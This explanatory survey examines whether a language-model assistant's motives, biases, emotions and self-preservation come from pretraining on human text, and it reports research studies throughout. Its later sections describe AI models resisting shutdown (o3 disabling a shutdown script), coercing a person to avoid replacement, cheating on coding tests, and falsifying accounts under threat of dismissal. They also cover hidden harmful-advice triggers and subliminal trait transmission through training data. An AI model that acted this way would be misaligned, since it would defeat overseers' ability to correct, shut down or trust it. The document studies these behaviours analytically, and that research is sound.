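### Reused representations and borrowed aims

The Assistant's internal workings overlap heavily with the network's representations of people, which suggests that post-training doesn't build the Assistant from scratch. Researchers can break a network's activity into features, each of which responds to a recognisable concept. Features found in a pretrained network usually still work after post-training. Some of the features it learned by predicting people respond to sycophancy, secrecy or sarcasm in ordinary text, and artificially activating one of these gives the Assistant the same trait.

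*The Assistant Axis* (2026) compares a model's internal activity as it plays many characters. The main direction of variation measures how far a character is from the default Assistant. Marks and colleagues report that the same direction already exists in the pretrained networks, where it seems to represent helpful, professional humans. Coding problems and how-to questions keep a model near its default, while emotional disclosures from users or pressure to reflect on how it works move it away.

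This evidence may make the theory look better supported than it is. Marks and colleagues point out that features inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than those learned later. If so, researchers would find the reused features and miss the others.

Some of the Assistant's apparent aims seem to come from fiction. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 how it differed from other assistants, and started its private reasoning with an unfinished sentence about not revealing its secret goal. The model completed the sentence with "making paperclips". An AI that turns the world into paperclips is a stock example in writing about AI risk, and Claude's post-training probably never rewarded that aim. More likely, the network produced a secret goal that suited an AI character.

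The experimenters had already said in their opening words that there was a secret goal, so the reply is good evidence of a represented motive but poor evidence of an operative one. To look for an operative motive, an experimenter would leave those words out and see whether the model ever gave up something else to get more paperclips made. Marks and colleagues report that assistants early in post-training sometimes express a wish to take over the world for paperclips, but this is much weaker evidence of an operative motive than acting on the wish would be.

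In a discussion of *the persona selection model* on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that most of this evidence would have seemed to support the theory whichever way it came out. For example, many people write insecure code through carelessness, so the theory could have explained a model that stayed harmless after training on such code as easily as one that became hostile. Marks replied that the theory predicts a rise in hostile behaviour, but not necessarily a large one. He also mentioned models that learned to use outdated names for birds and then answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century. The reader agreed that the opposite result would have been hard to present as support, but still wanted predictions made in advance.

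### Whether the network has aims of its own

The deeper disagreement is over how much of an assistant's behaviour the Assistant character explains. One extreme view likens the network to a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories that became an internet emblem for language models. On this view, the network has alien aims of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask. The opposite extreme likens the network to an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own.

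The RLHF Book, an online textbook, records a 2023 exchange in which a LessWrong writer asked why there should be anything behind the mask except more masks. Gwern answered that masks don't compute, so something beneath them has to do the acting. That is true, but it doesn't establish whose aims the acting serves. As with Cohen and Hutter's planning routine, a network could compute what a character would do without using the result to pursue aims of its own.

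Marks and colleagues also describe views between the extremes. In one of these, the router view, post-training adds simple machinery that selects which character answers. Suppose a network can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If engineers train it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to play a lying Alice, or to switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. If it switched to Bob, users would be deceived even though his denials were sincere and no character had a motive to deceive them.

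On the actor view, a second human-like character plays the Assistant and may distort the role for its own purposes. On the narrative view, the network predicts a whole story in which the Assistant appears, and the plot might require a helpful AI to go bad. In the LessWrong discussion, AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo said he expects heavy reinforcement learning to distort the Assistant itself until the distinction between character and network breaks down.

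| View | Whose motives the assistant would have | What would count against the view |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | The Assistant's, assembled from characters in the training text | One aim that persists in every role, even where it conflicts with the role |
| Router | Those of whichever character is answering, plus an aim built into the switching | The same behaviour when researchers prevent any change of character |
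| Shoggoth | The network's own, possibly unlike any person's | The Assistant's traits predict its conduct even where dropping the mask would pay |
| Actor | Those of the character playing the Assistant, when it departs from the role | No trace of a second character in the network's activity during such departures |
| Narrative | The Assistant's, but an implied author may bend what happens to it | The Assistant behaves the same whatever kind of story the context suggests |
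| Distorted Assistant | The Assistant's, reshaped by whatever training rewarded | Traits learned in pretraining predict its conduct equally well after much more reinforcement |

There are two reasons to expect the character to explain most of an assistant's behaviour. Pretraining has already taught the network to simulate people pursuing goals, and adapting that ability is easier than building a new one. Post-training also mostly rewards things that a helpful person might write. But neither reason holds for every kind of training. Networks have become superhuman at chess and Go through reinforcement learning alone, without human games to imitate, so a network can acquire goal-directed behaviour that does not come from a persona.

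Models that have finished training still behave mostly like pretrained models outside conversations. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversational format, it treated the request as part of a computer file and continued the file. Marks and colleagues count such behaviour as evidence against strong versions of the shoggoth view, because a network with its own aims should pursue them outside conversations too.

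A coin-toss experiment suggests the opposite. A user's message told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that a coin toss would decide whether its task was a dice problem (heads) or writing a program for poisoning a city's water (tails). The message stopped just before the result, and the model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variants, including ones that swapped the sides, the model was more likely to continue with whichever outcome led to a task the Assistant prefers. The pretrained version typically gave the two sides about equal chances.

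The Assistant's preferences had affected that message even though the Assistant was not the one speaking. The network itself may have acquired those preferences, or the Assistant's traits may have spread to everything the network writes. A more mundane possibility is that training against harmful text made the network less likely to write anything that leads towards such text. Repeating the coin toss while the model plays a villain would help to separate these explanations from one in which the outcome matches the wishes of whichever character the model is playing.

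In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had two open models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B, choose repeatedly between pairs of tasks. They then trained linear probes on the models' internal activations to predict how strongly the Assistant preferred each task. In Gemma, they added the probe's direction to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. The chance of choosing the first task ranged from about 1% to about 99%, depending on the sign and strength of the change.

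They then prompted Gemma to play other characters, including an evil one whose preferences had a correlation of −0.15 with the Assistant's. If the probe had learned only the Assistant's preferences, its readings should have correlated no better than that with the evil character's preferences, but the correlation was +0.24. The same direction also steered the choices of all six characters they tried. The network therefore seems to reuse some of the same mechanisms for preferences across characters, while the character determines what it prefers.

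This is some evidence against the shoggoth view. If a single agent with fixed tastes stood behind every character, probes trained on several characters might have converged on those tastes, and Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign that they did. But a correlation of 0.24 is weak, and the characters came from prompts rather than from long training. A linear probe trained on choices between ordinary tasks could also miss an aim that rarely affects those choices.

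Some of a model's own tendencies do show in the characters it plays. *ANIMASK* (2026) gave six models from different providers characters with explicit, conflicting goals and had them act out 40 stories. The most common ending was a standstill in which the characters kept their goals, avoided anything irreversible and waited. If the models had simulated each character faithfully, their choices should have varied more with the role. But the shared caution could come from the Assistant's carefulness carrying over into other characters as easily as from the network's own aim.

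The balance may change as reinforcement learning takes up more of training. In Kokotajlo's account, an assistant might come to believe that a convenient turn of phrase isn't really a lie. Or it might gather resources at first to be helpful, and later want them for their own sake. Its motives would have developed from human ones without matching those of anyone in the training text. Marks compared this to mammals' forelimbs, which share an ancestral structure but have become wings, flippers and hands.

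Marks and colleagues had no sense that their account became less predictive during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they describe this as an intuition, not a measurement. Anthropic is also less confident about how complete the account is and whether it will remain a good one. Researchers could test a model at intervals during reinforcement learning to measure whether features inherited from pretraining still predict its choices. If those features became steadily less predictive while the model pursued goals more consistently, a growing share of its motives would be coming from something other than the people it first learned to imitate.

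## Human biases, emotions and self-preservation in language models

A model that learned from people might make the same mistakes they do, change its behavior under pressure as they do, and resist being switched off. Researchers have found versions of all three in language models. But a human-like trait in a finished assistant could come from the text it learned to predict, from post-training, or from a prompt that encourages it. The model might also represent the trait internally without the trait affecting its behavior.

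### Where cognitive biases come from

People tend to say they would put more of a budget into a project if they are first asked whether they would put in more than 74%. This bias is called anchoring, and many language models show it too, along with other human biases. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) investigated whether such biases come from pretraining or from instruction data, the example requests and answers that developers use in post-training.

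They trained two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on both the instruction dataset normally used with each model and the one used with the other, repeating each combination three times with different random seeds. If the instruction data causes the biases, models trained on the same dataset should have similar biases, whereas if pretraining causes them, models that share a pretrained network should have similar biases.

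The researchers scored 32 biases by comparing a model's answers to a neutral prompt with its answers to one containing something like the 74% question. Scores run from −1 to 1, with positive scores for the expected human error and negative scores for the opposite error. A model's 32 scores make up its bias profile.

Profiles of models from the same pretrained network were about 11% closer together, on average, than profiles of models from different ones (distances of 1.18 and 1.33). Profiles of models trained on the same dataset were only about 4% closer than those of models trained on different ones (1.24 and 1.28). Only the grouping by pretrained network was significantly better than chance. In a finer comparison of individual scenarios, both groupings were. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned.

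Pretraining therefore had more influence than instruction data on which biases these models showed. It is less clear whether the models copied the biases from people. The table gives scores for the certainty effect (an excessive preference for sure gains) and belief bias (judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable).

| Bias | OLMo, pretrained | OLMo, fine-tuned | T5, pretrained | T5, fine-tuned |
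|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

The pretrained models showed almost no bias on these tests. Itzhak and colleagues assume that pretraining creates a latent bias and fine-tuning brings it out. That would explain the results, but pretrained models also often fail to follow a test's instructions, which might put their scores near zero whatever they had learned. Two of fine-tuned OLMo's scores are also negative, meaning that it made the opposite error to humans, which it is unlikely to have copied from them. The two networks differ in design and size as well as in training text, so the effect attributed to pretraining combines all three. Isolating the effect of the text would require pretraining the same network on different collections,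 which the researchers considered too expensive.

These biases affect the models' behavior. The experiment shows that their pattern comes mainly from the pretrained network, but it doesn't show that they come from the biases of the people who wrote the text.

### Post-training makes models worse at predicting people

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, directly measured how well models predict human choices. They assembled transcripts of hundreds of psychology experiments, with about 26 million responses from 208,021 participants. In one experiment, people pressed a key to say whether "seaplane" or "bunkpunk" was an English word. The researchers evaluated each model's predictions of the participants' responses with the same logarithmic score that behavioural cloning maximises.

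Pretrained models nearly always predicted people better than their post-trained versions did. The differences were small. As a fraction of a standard deviation, the average loss was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason at length. But the loss has grown over successive generations of Qwen, a family of Chinese open models:

| Generation | Loss from instruction training |
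|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

Over the same generations, the pretrained models got better at predicting people. Post-training reduced this ability most in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that pretrained models learn the shortcuts people take when they reason, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. They ruled out the simplest alternative, that post-training only makes models more certain of the same predictions, by showing that post-trained models' most likely answers also matched people's less often.

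Post-training doesn't always have this effect. Researchers fine-tuned a model called Centaur on human responses from some of the experiments, and it predicted people better, by 0.28 standard deviations, in experiments it had not seen. But telling a model a participant's age, nationality or diagnosis made almost no difference (between −0.02 and 0.02). The models had learned how people respond in general but could not use such facts to predict how one person would respond.

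This need not conflict with the near-zero biases of Itzhak and colleagues' pretrained models, because the tasks were different. Itzhak and colleagues asked models to answer questions themselves, while Binz and colleagues had them continue a record of somebody else's answers. A model could predict that a participant will fall for an anchor without falling for it in its own answers. The ability to predict people's errors is a represented bias, and it clearly comes from pretraining, since the models have it before post-training begins.

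### Motives attributed to a whistleblower

The whistleblower study is evidence that models do not even represent human motives in the proportions that people do. In the free-text part, Wu and Shi used answers from 201 people who had read about an insurance employee whose colleagues were giving customers misleading advice. The story had four versions, in which the employee kept quiet, reported the advice inside the company, told the regulator or went to a newspaper, and participants explained why. Depending on the version, 8.5% to 16.3% of their answers mentioned a wish to harm, embarrass or get back at the colleagues. Gemma 4 12B completed a sentence about the same employee's reasons 100 times per version, and mentioned such a wish in 0% to 1% of completions.

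The model could produce the motive when the story included a reason for it. When a sentence about the employee's grudge was added, 55% to 93% of completions mentioned a wish to harm the colleagues. With an irrelevant sentence about moving an armchair instead, the figure stayed at 0% to 7%.

Post-training might have taught the model to suspect malice without mentioning it. Wu and Shi tested this in their story about a physician. The probes had read 0.10 and 0.16 for intent to harm, and the model's own ratings on the same scale were −0.02 and 0.01. The difference was not statistically significant, so there was no sign of an unreported suspicion. When the physician went to the press, the probe reading rose to 0.53 and the model's rating to 0.46.

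For the kinder motives, by contrast, the model's ratings were higher than the probe readings. For a physician who reported the fraud internally, the probe reading for duty was 0.69 and the rating was 1.18. For concern for others, the reading was 0.05 and the rating was 0.79. A probe can miss information stored in another form, but these probes did detect duty when the story stated it outright.

All of these results concern motives that a model attributes to others. The physician and the insurance employee are characters, and the model had nothing to gain or lose by what they did. Someone who rarely suspects others of spite may be kind or naive, or may be spiteful and bad at recognising it. The study therefore shows that the model represents this motive more weakly than people do, but not whether the motive drives the model's own behaviour. It also leaves the source of the difference open,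 because the probe results come from the post-trained model. Running the same probes on the pretrained version would help to show whether post-training reduced the suspicion or pretraining never instilled it.

### How researchers found emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, the best evidence of human-like influences on an assistant's own behaviour comes from manipulating its internal activity. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, listed 171 words for emotions, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding". They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each, in which a character felt that emotion, then recorded the network's activity as it read them back. If ā(e) is the average activity over the stories for emotion e, the vector for that emotion is

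v(e) = ā(e) − (1/171) Σ ā(k),

where the sum runs over all 171 emotions. The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common, such as being stories. The researchers also removed the main directions in which activity varied across emotionally neutral text.

The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user said they felt great after taking a painkiller and asked for help getting more. When only the dose changed, from 1,000 mg to a life-threatening 8,000 mg, the "terrified" vector became much more active in the network's later layers.

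To see whether the vectors affect choices, Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64, and gave each activity an Elo rating, as in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised its rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. By the usual Elo formula, the model would then choose an activity it had previously chosen half the time about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile".

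### Desperation, calm and misconduct

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, describes two tests of misconduct. In one, the model played an office assistant that was about to be replaced and had learned something compromising about the person responsible. Across several such scenarios, an early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 used coercion in 22% of runs. Strengthening the "desperate" vector raised that rate, and strengthening the "calm" vector lowered it. The released model rarely behaves this way.

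The other test used programming tasks that the model could not complete without cheating. The "desperate" vector became more active after each failed attempt, peaked when the model considered cheating, and subsided once the cheat worked. Strengthening this vector made the model cheat more often, and strengthening the "calm" vector made it cheat less often.

A moderate increase in "anger" led to more coercion, but a large one made the model reveal the secret to the whole company and so lose its leverage. Weakening "nervous" also increased coercion, perhaps because it removed some hesitation.

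When the researchers weakened "calm", the model cheated and its writing included outbursts in capital letters. Strengthening "desperate" led to just as much cheating, but the writing was sometimes composed and methodical. As with the blame-avoiding clone's defensive notes, a model's tone is not a reliable guide to what drives its choices.

Changing these vectors changes what the model does. They influence choices as different as coercing a colleague and cheating on a test, as a copied anxiety should. But they don't amount to a lasting mood, because they also track a user's emotions while the model reads the user's message, and a character's emotions while it writes a story. On a set of prompts where the vectors' values at the end of the user's message should differ from their values just before the model's reply, the correlation between the two was only 0.11. A vector can therefore represent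 someone else's desperation in one passage and influence the Assistant's behavior in the next.

Artificially strengthening a vector shows that it can cause misconduct, but not that it normally does. The rise in the "desperate" vector before the model cheated makes it more likely that the vector normally contributes to cheating. A stronger test would hold the vector at its usual level during the failed attempts and count how often the model still cheated.

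### Why the emotions might come from human text

According to Anthropic, the model inherited the vectors from pretraining, where they helped it predict what people would write. In post-training, developers can't specify how the Assistant should act in every situation, and the model may rely on what it learned about people in the situations they leave out. Anthropic compares the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's feelings affect the performance.

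There is evidence that the representations come from pretraining, but post-training changed when the vectors become active. In Sonnet 4.5, it made "broody", "gloomy" and "reflective" more active, and "enthusiastic" and "exasperated" less active. The coercion and cheating experiments used post-trained models, so it is unclear how much the link from desperation to misconduct also comes from pretraining.

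The vectors might not represent emotions. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) argues that the method cannot separate an emotion from the kind of situation that usually goes with it. Stories about desperate people tend to involve deadlines, debts and a lack of options, so the "desperate" vector might encode "few options left". Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that some contamination of this kind is likely. Stories about people who stay calm when they have no options left, or who despair when they have many, would help separate the two. Even if the objection is right, the model could have learned from people what someone with few options tends to do.

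*Do bots feel bad?* (2026) asks whether any of the states found in this study and two others plays the role of valence, the quality that makes a state good or bad for whoever is in it. One way to test this is to see whether a model in an apparently bad state tries to get out of it.

### The Pain Axis and the dispute over relief

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, examined 25 open models and found in each a direction in the network's activity that separates sentences about pain from sentences about fear, anger, bad news and painless sensations. The direction responded more to descriptions of pain than to descriptions of injuries that didn't hurt, so it wasn't simply detecting injury. It was as clear in pretrained models as in post-trained ones, which suggests that it forms in pretraining.

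They then added this direction to the activity of Qwen 2.5 models while the models chose between two buttons. They had first fine-tuned the models to stop them from reciting that an AI has no feelings. The table shows how often the 32-billion-parameter model chose the first option in each pair. The random and sadness directions had the same strength as the pain direction.

| Choice | No added direction | Random | Sadness | Pain |
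|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos or do nothing | 0% | 13% | 59% | 75% |
| Delete its own weights or do nothing | 5% | 21% | 58% | 75% |
| Delete the user's photos or turn on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 10% | 83% |
| Give a false answer or an accurate one | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |

The dispute is about what these choices mean. The experiment copied studies in which animals in pain take more painkillers. Pressing a "relief" button removed the pain direction in some trials and secretly changed nothing in others. On the harmful buttons, the two larger models pressed the same button again in 24% to 72% of trials after real relief and in 88% to 97% after fake relief. This resembles how an animal stops taking a painkiller once it works.

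But the gap between fake and real relief was almost as large when the experimenters added a random direction (52 percentage points in the 32-billion-parameter model, compared with 58 for pain). The models apparently repeated themselves more while any added direction was active. An independent replication by Allchin and co-authors in September 2026 gave its conclusion in its title, *Steering, not relief-seeking*. The October version of *The Pain Axis* agrees with it and reports further evidence:

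- When relief cost nothing, the model chose it 56% of the time with the pain direction and 86% without.
- It chose to delete the photos 75% of the time when the button promised nothing else, but only 55% when the button also promised to relieve its pain.
- Asked in a separate test which button would be better to press and which worse, it named the harmful one in answer to both questions on 52% of prompts.

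The pain direction affects the model's choices, but not by supplying a motive to escape pain, because the choices don't depend on whether a button brings relief. Tagliabue and colleagues think the direction disrupts the model's avoidance of harm, and they compare this to animals that stop trying to escape pain they can't control. Given the answers about which button was better, the results don't show a preference for harm.

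There is also no evidence that the direction normally has this effect. It became active when users insulted the model or dismissed its work, but in 140 such conversations without the direction added, the model never chose the harmful button in 560 opportunities. When the direction was added at half the original strength, most choices stayed close to normal, and at one and a half times the original strength, they depended on which button came first.

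Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, confirmed that the pain direction leads to harmful choices and tested whether models could report it. With the direction added, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model deleted photos instead of turning on a lamp in 80% to 83% of trials. When asked what had changed, the model never named pain in 2,880 trials. Yet a linear probe could distinguish pain from sadness almost perfectly in the model's activity as it began its answer. After a little training on the task, the model could report the state correctly every time. A language model's failure to report an internal state is therefore weak evidence that the state is absent.

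Ferrara also tested whether the direction merely detects the topic of pain. Sentences about the speaker's own pain registered about twice as strongly as matching sentences about a third person's, which would not be expected if the direction detected only the topic. But threats and insults aimed at the assistant registered more strongly than the same words aimed at a user or a colleague only in some early and middle layers of the networks, and less strongly at the end. The direction carries some information about whose pain is involved, but it isn't specific to the model's own.

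### Two accounts of self-preservation

AI assistants sometimes interfere with attempts to shut them down or replace them. In *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) liken this to the survival needs in Maslow's hierarchy of needs, which they describe as leaving people whose survival is at risk with little motivation for ethics or law. They suggest that models learned a similar pattern from people.

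Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, defends the other account, which Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom developed before language models existed. It holds that almost any goal gives a system a reason to stay on, because the system can't finish its task once it is off. If the chance of success is p when the system keeps running and q when it is shut down, the strength of its reason to resist shutdown is proportional to p − q. A chess program whose only goal was to win would have this reason during a game, even if it had no fear of death and had copied nothing from anyone.

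The evidence for the behaviour is better than the evidence for either explanation. In tests that Chin reviews, the research organisation Palisade gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 disabled the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. When instructed to allow the shutdown, it still disabled the script in 7 of 100. Claude and Gemini models almost always complied under the same conditions. All of these models had learned from human text and had a task to finish, so neither explanation accounts for the difference by itself. Palisade's researchers suspected reinforcement learning on maths and code, which can reward a model for getting around obstacles.

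Palisade also found more resistance when it told the models that they would never run again. This slightly favours the view that models inherit self-preservation from people, to whom permanence matters a great deal. A model that was only trying to finish its maths problems would have had no extra reason to resist, because any shutdown would have stopped it from finishing. But the extra words may also have made the shutdown more prominent, or suggested a story in which an AI fights for its life.

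Lu and colleagues had four models manage a company's accounts and told them that consecutive losses would lead to their dismissal. None falsified a report in the two profitable years. By the third year of losses, between 40% and 80% of runs did, depending on the model, with only five runs per model. The test measures what the models did, but the comparison doesn't isolate self-preservation as the motive. A model that wanted to please the board would also have had more reason to falsify the accounts in a bad year. Runs with losses but no threat of dismissal would separate the two motives.

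They also wrote 1,000 scenarios in which a model could protect itself by harming others. Each model had to write a public thought and a hidden "inner" thought, and make a choice in each. GPT-5-Chat chose the harmful option in 0.9% of its public thoughts and 92.7% of its inner ones. As with Claude Opus 4's paperclips, the model was prompted to produce something hidden, so these figures are poor evidence of a motive that drives its behavior. The researchers found an internal direction for self-preservation that correlated with the harmful choices, and intervening on it could change them, but this doesn't show where the direction came from.

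A model's statements about survival can also differ from its behavior. *Disentangling Self-Preservation in Language Models* reports that removing a direction associated with refusals from Gemma 3 27B raised the share of answers affirming self-preservation from 11.4% to 61.4%, which suggests that post-training suppresses such answers. Adding a different direction cut coercion in a replacement scenario by 46 percentage points, apparently through a mechanism separate from both refusals and the self-preservation answers.

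### What would tell the two accounts apart

The existing tests usually threaten the model and its task together. Separating them would give different predictions:

| Situation | If the model fears its own end | If it only wants to finish its task |
|---|---|---|
| A successor will finish the task equally well | Resists | Accepts, because p = q |
| Shutting down is part of the task | Hesitates or delays | Shuts down |
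| It has no task in hand | Resists | Has no reason to resist |
| Someone cancels the task but leaves it running | Has little reason to resist | Resists |

The experimenter would have to make sure the model believed its successor was equally good. A model with a 90% chance of success that expected its successor to have a 70% chance would still have a reason to stay on. A model that resisted half as often once it had a capable successor might have both motives.

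Even clear results would identify the motive without proving its source. People protect their projects as well as their lives, so a model could have learned single-minded devotion to a task from human text. It could also have learned to resist shutdown by imitating AIs in fiction. To trace the source, researchers could run the same four tests on a model after pretraining and at intervals during reinforcement learning. Resistance that was strong from the start and didn't depend on the task would favour inheritance. The goal account would be more likely if resistance appeared only as the model got better at completing tasks. Deliberately changing the training text would be a more decisive test.

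Both accounts could be partly right. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* describes models trained with reward and punishment to navigate an emotionally neutral maze. The internal direction associated with punishment lined up with negative emotions, and adding it made the models describe themselves negatively in unrelated settings. The representation existed before the maze training. Reinforcement learning might likewise give a model a reason to avoid shutdown, and that reason might act through representations of fear or desperation that the model first formed to predict people.

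## Experiments that train on a hidden motive and test for it elsewhere

Nobody chose which fears and grudges went into the text that language models learned from, so it is hard to trace a model's behaviour back to them. Experimenters can avoid this problem by choosing a motive, adding it to new training data and testing for it in situations the data didn't cover. Several groups did this in 2025 and 2026, and their results depended heavily on what traces the motive left in the data.

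### A dislike of spreadsheets

In *Story Imprinting*, Cocola, McKinney, Mayne and colleagues (2026) generated thousands of short stories in which one person helps another with a task. The helper always gives good advice and never says whether they enjoy the work. Only their body language, described in the narration, shows it. When a colleague mentions a spreadsheet, for example, one helper's hands go straight to the keyboard, while another's freeze over the keys. One model wrote the dialogue and a second added the narration, so the researchers could vary the body language without changing the advice. They discarded any story in which either of two other models found the preference stated explicitly.

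They then fine-tuned Kimi-K2.6, a Chinese open model, on 4,000 stories of one kind and asked it, as an ordinary assistant, to choose between pairs of tasks.

| Stories used in training | Chose spreadsheets over emotional support | Chose logic puzzles over comfort media |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 38% |
| Neutral narration | 43% | 36% |
| Helper seems to like spreadsheets | 66% | 61% |
| Helper seems to dislike spreadsheets | 16% | 32% |

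The last column covers tasks that did not appear in any of the stories, such as solving a hard Sudoku or recommending a romance novel to suit someone's mood. The preference spread to these tasks mainly in one direction, since the drop from 36% to 32% is small. Helpers who seemed to like spreadsheets also seemed to dislike comforting people, and vice versa, so the figures do not show how much each attitude contributed.

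As in the invented hospital, the recorded advice in this experiment is equally good whatever the helper's attitude. But the narration provides evidence of that attitude, while the hospital's files contain no evidence of the doctors' fear. The result therefore shows that a model's own choices can come to reflect an attitude it has only seen described, but not that a model can recover an attitude when the data contains no evidence of it.

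The model also gave up nothing by making these choices. A more demanding test would let it avoid a spreadsheet task only by accepting some drawback, such as a longer task of another kind, and check whether it did.

### Harmful advice after an insult

In another experiment, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 stories. In 100 of them, a helper gives good advice until the other person insults them, then switches to subtly harmful advice. A second model then played a user seeking advice on new topics. The fine-tuned assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user turned rude and in none where the user stayed polite. After training on harmless stories alone, the rate with rude users was 0.9%.

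This looks like spite, and it passes part of the test for a copied motive because the behaviour comes and goes with the circumstance that provokes it. But the model might have learned only a rule that bad advice follows an insult. Having the rude user ask on behalf of a sick neighbour would help distinguish the two explanations. A spiteful model should sabotage less because it has no quarrel with the neighbour, while a model following the rule would sabotage as often as before. It would also be useful to test what happens after the user apologises. In the existing conversations, the assistant tended to keep sabotaging after the insult instead of becoming helpful again.

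### Which characters the assistant takes after

Training text contains people with opposite motives, so it matters whose motives an assistant picks up. Cocola and colleagues had helpful characters start talking about bees when someone told them not to do something, and had dismissive characters start talking about crows. An assistant would not normally do either, so if it started talking about bees or crows, that would show which kind of character had influenced it.

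After training on 4,000 stories of each kind, the assistant produced the helpful character's quirk in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive character's in about 10%. The researchers swapped the bees and crows in half the runs, so the gap doesn't come from bees being easier to learn. The gap narrowed to about 30% versus 20% when both characters were polite but one gave help and the other asked for it. Instructing the assistant to be dismissive reversed the preference, so the model had learned both quirks and expressed the one that fitted the character it was playing.

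The assistant was unexpectedly more likely to adopt the quirks and opinions of helpers associated with prestigious universities. The researchers wrote stories with a blank for a university's name on a mug or sweatshirt, then filled in the names so that half of the helpers were associated with places like Yale and the other half with places like Middle Tennessee State. The assistant adopted the first group's quirk 49.6% of the time and the second group's 21.7% of the time. When the characters from prestigious universities argued for putting future generations first, 54.8% of the assistant's answers to open questions took that side, compared with 21.1% when those characters argued for people alive today.

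An assistant may therefore be more likely to inherit the anxieties of a courteous, expert adviser than those of an obvious crank. This would make unwanted motives harder to filter out of training data, because the most influential examples would also look like the best ones. However, the stories were synthetic and repetitive, and the effect in a model without post-training was much weaker when the researchers mixed them with ordinary pretraining text.

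### Whether surface patterns explain the results

A model trained on text that often mentions crows soon after the word "don't" might mention crows for that reason alone. Cocola and colleagues accept that this happens to some extent, but argue that it can't explain all the results. The insults and the harmful advice were worded differently in each scenario, and the test scenarios were new. The quirks also appeared when the trigger came in the user's first message, although in the stories it always came later.

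The difference between helpful and dismissive characters is weaker evidence than the university result. An assistant playing a dismissive character writes dismissive replies before the trigger arrives, and the tone of those replies could be the cue. The university result is harder to explain this way, because the two groups differed only in the names, which had no part in ordinary chats with the assistant.

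Copied statements can't explain the spreadsheet result, because no character ever stated a preference. But the model may have just learned to associate spreadsheets with unpleasant descriptions. Stories in which the helper hates spreadsheets and the other person loves them would help to test this. If the assistant took on the helper's attitude, the model would have distinguished it from the other person's.

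Cocola and colleagues describe the effect as pattern matching on the network's internal state. After an insult, the state in a chat is similar enough to the state in a story that the same behaviour follows. They think this fits poorly with the persona selection model, because a story about somebody else is not direct evidence about the Assistant, and a habit of mentioning bees is unlikely to belong to any character from pretraining. Their account allows an abstract disposition to move from a human character to an assistant that still identifies itself as an AI, without requiring the model to have a goal.

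### A preference hidden in numbers

Training data can pass on a trait without mentioning it. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud and colleagues told a model, the teacher, that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any output that mentioned the trait, then fine-tuned a second copy of the model, the student, on the remaining numbers without telling it about owls. The student became more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. They called this effect subliminal learning. It works most reliably when teacher and student share a base model.

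Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, worked out much of the mechanism. A steering vector is a fixed push applied to a network's internal activity. If h(s, x) is that activity when the network reads the instruction s followed by the request x, the teacher's vector is

v_teacher = E[h(trait, x) − h(neutral, x)],

the average change caused by the instruction to love owls. The student's vector, v_student, is the average change caused by its training, with a neutral instruction both times. The two vectors moved steadily into alignment as training went on. When the researchers removed v_teacher from the teacher's activity but left the instruction in place, the resulting numbers transmitted almost nothing. Undoing the change along v_student in a trained student removed more than half of the effect.

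A push towards owls also makes some numbers slightly more likely, because of accidents in how that network developed. The student can predict the numbers better by learning the same push, which makes it favour owls too. In another network, a push towards owls affects numbers differently. Blank and colleagues tested this with two open models, Qwen and OLMo. A vector from either model generally helped that model predict its own trait-influenced output, but OLMo's vectors made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

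Their account also predicts which traits will transfer. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the teacher's vector directly to Qwen's activations never produced a preference for the animal, and students trained on the teacher's numbers did not acquire one either.

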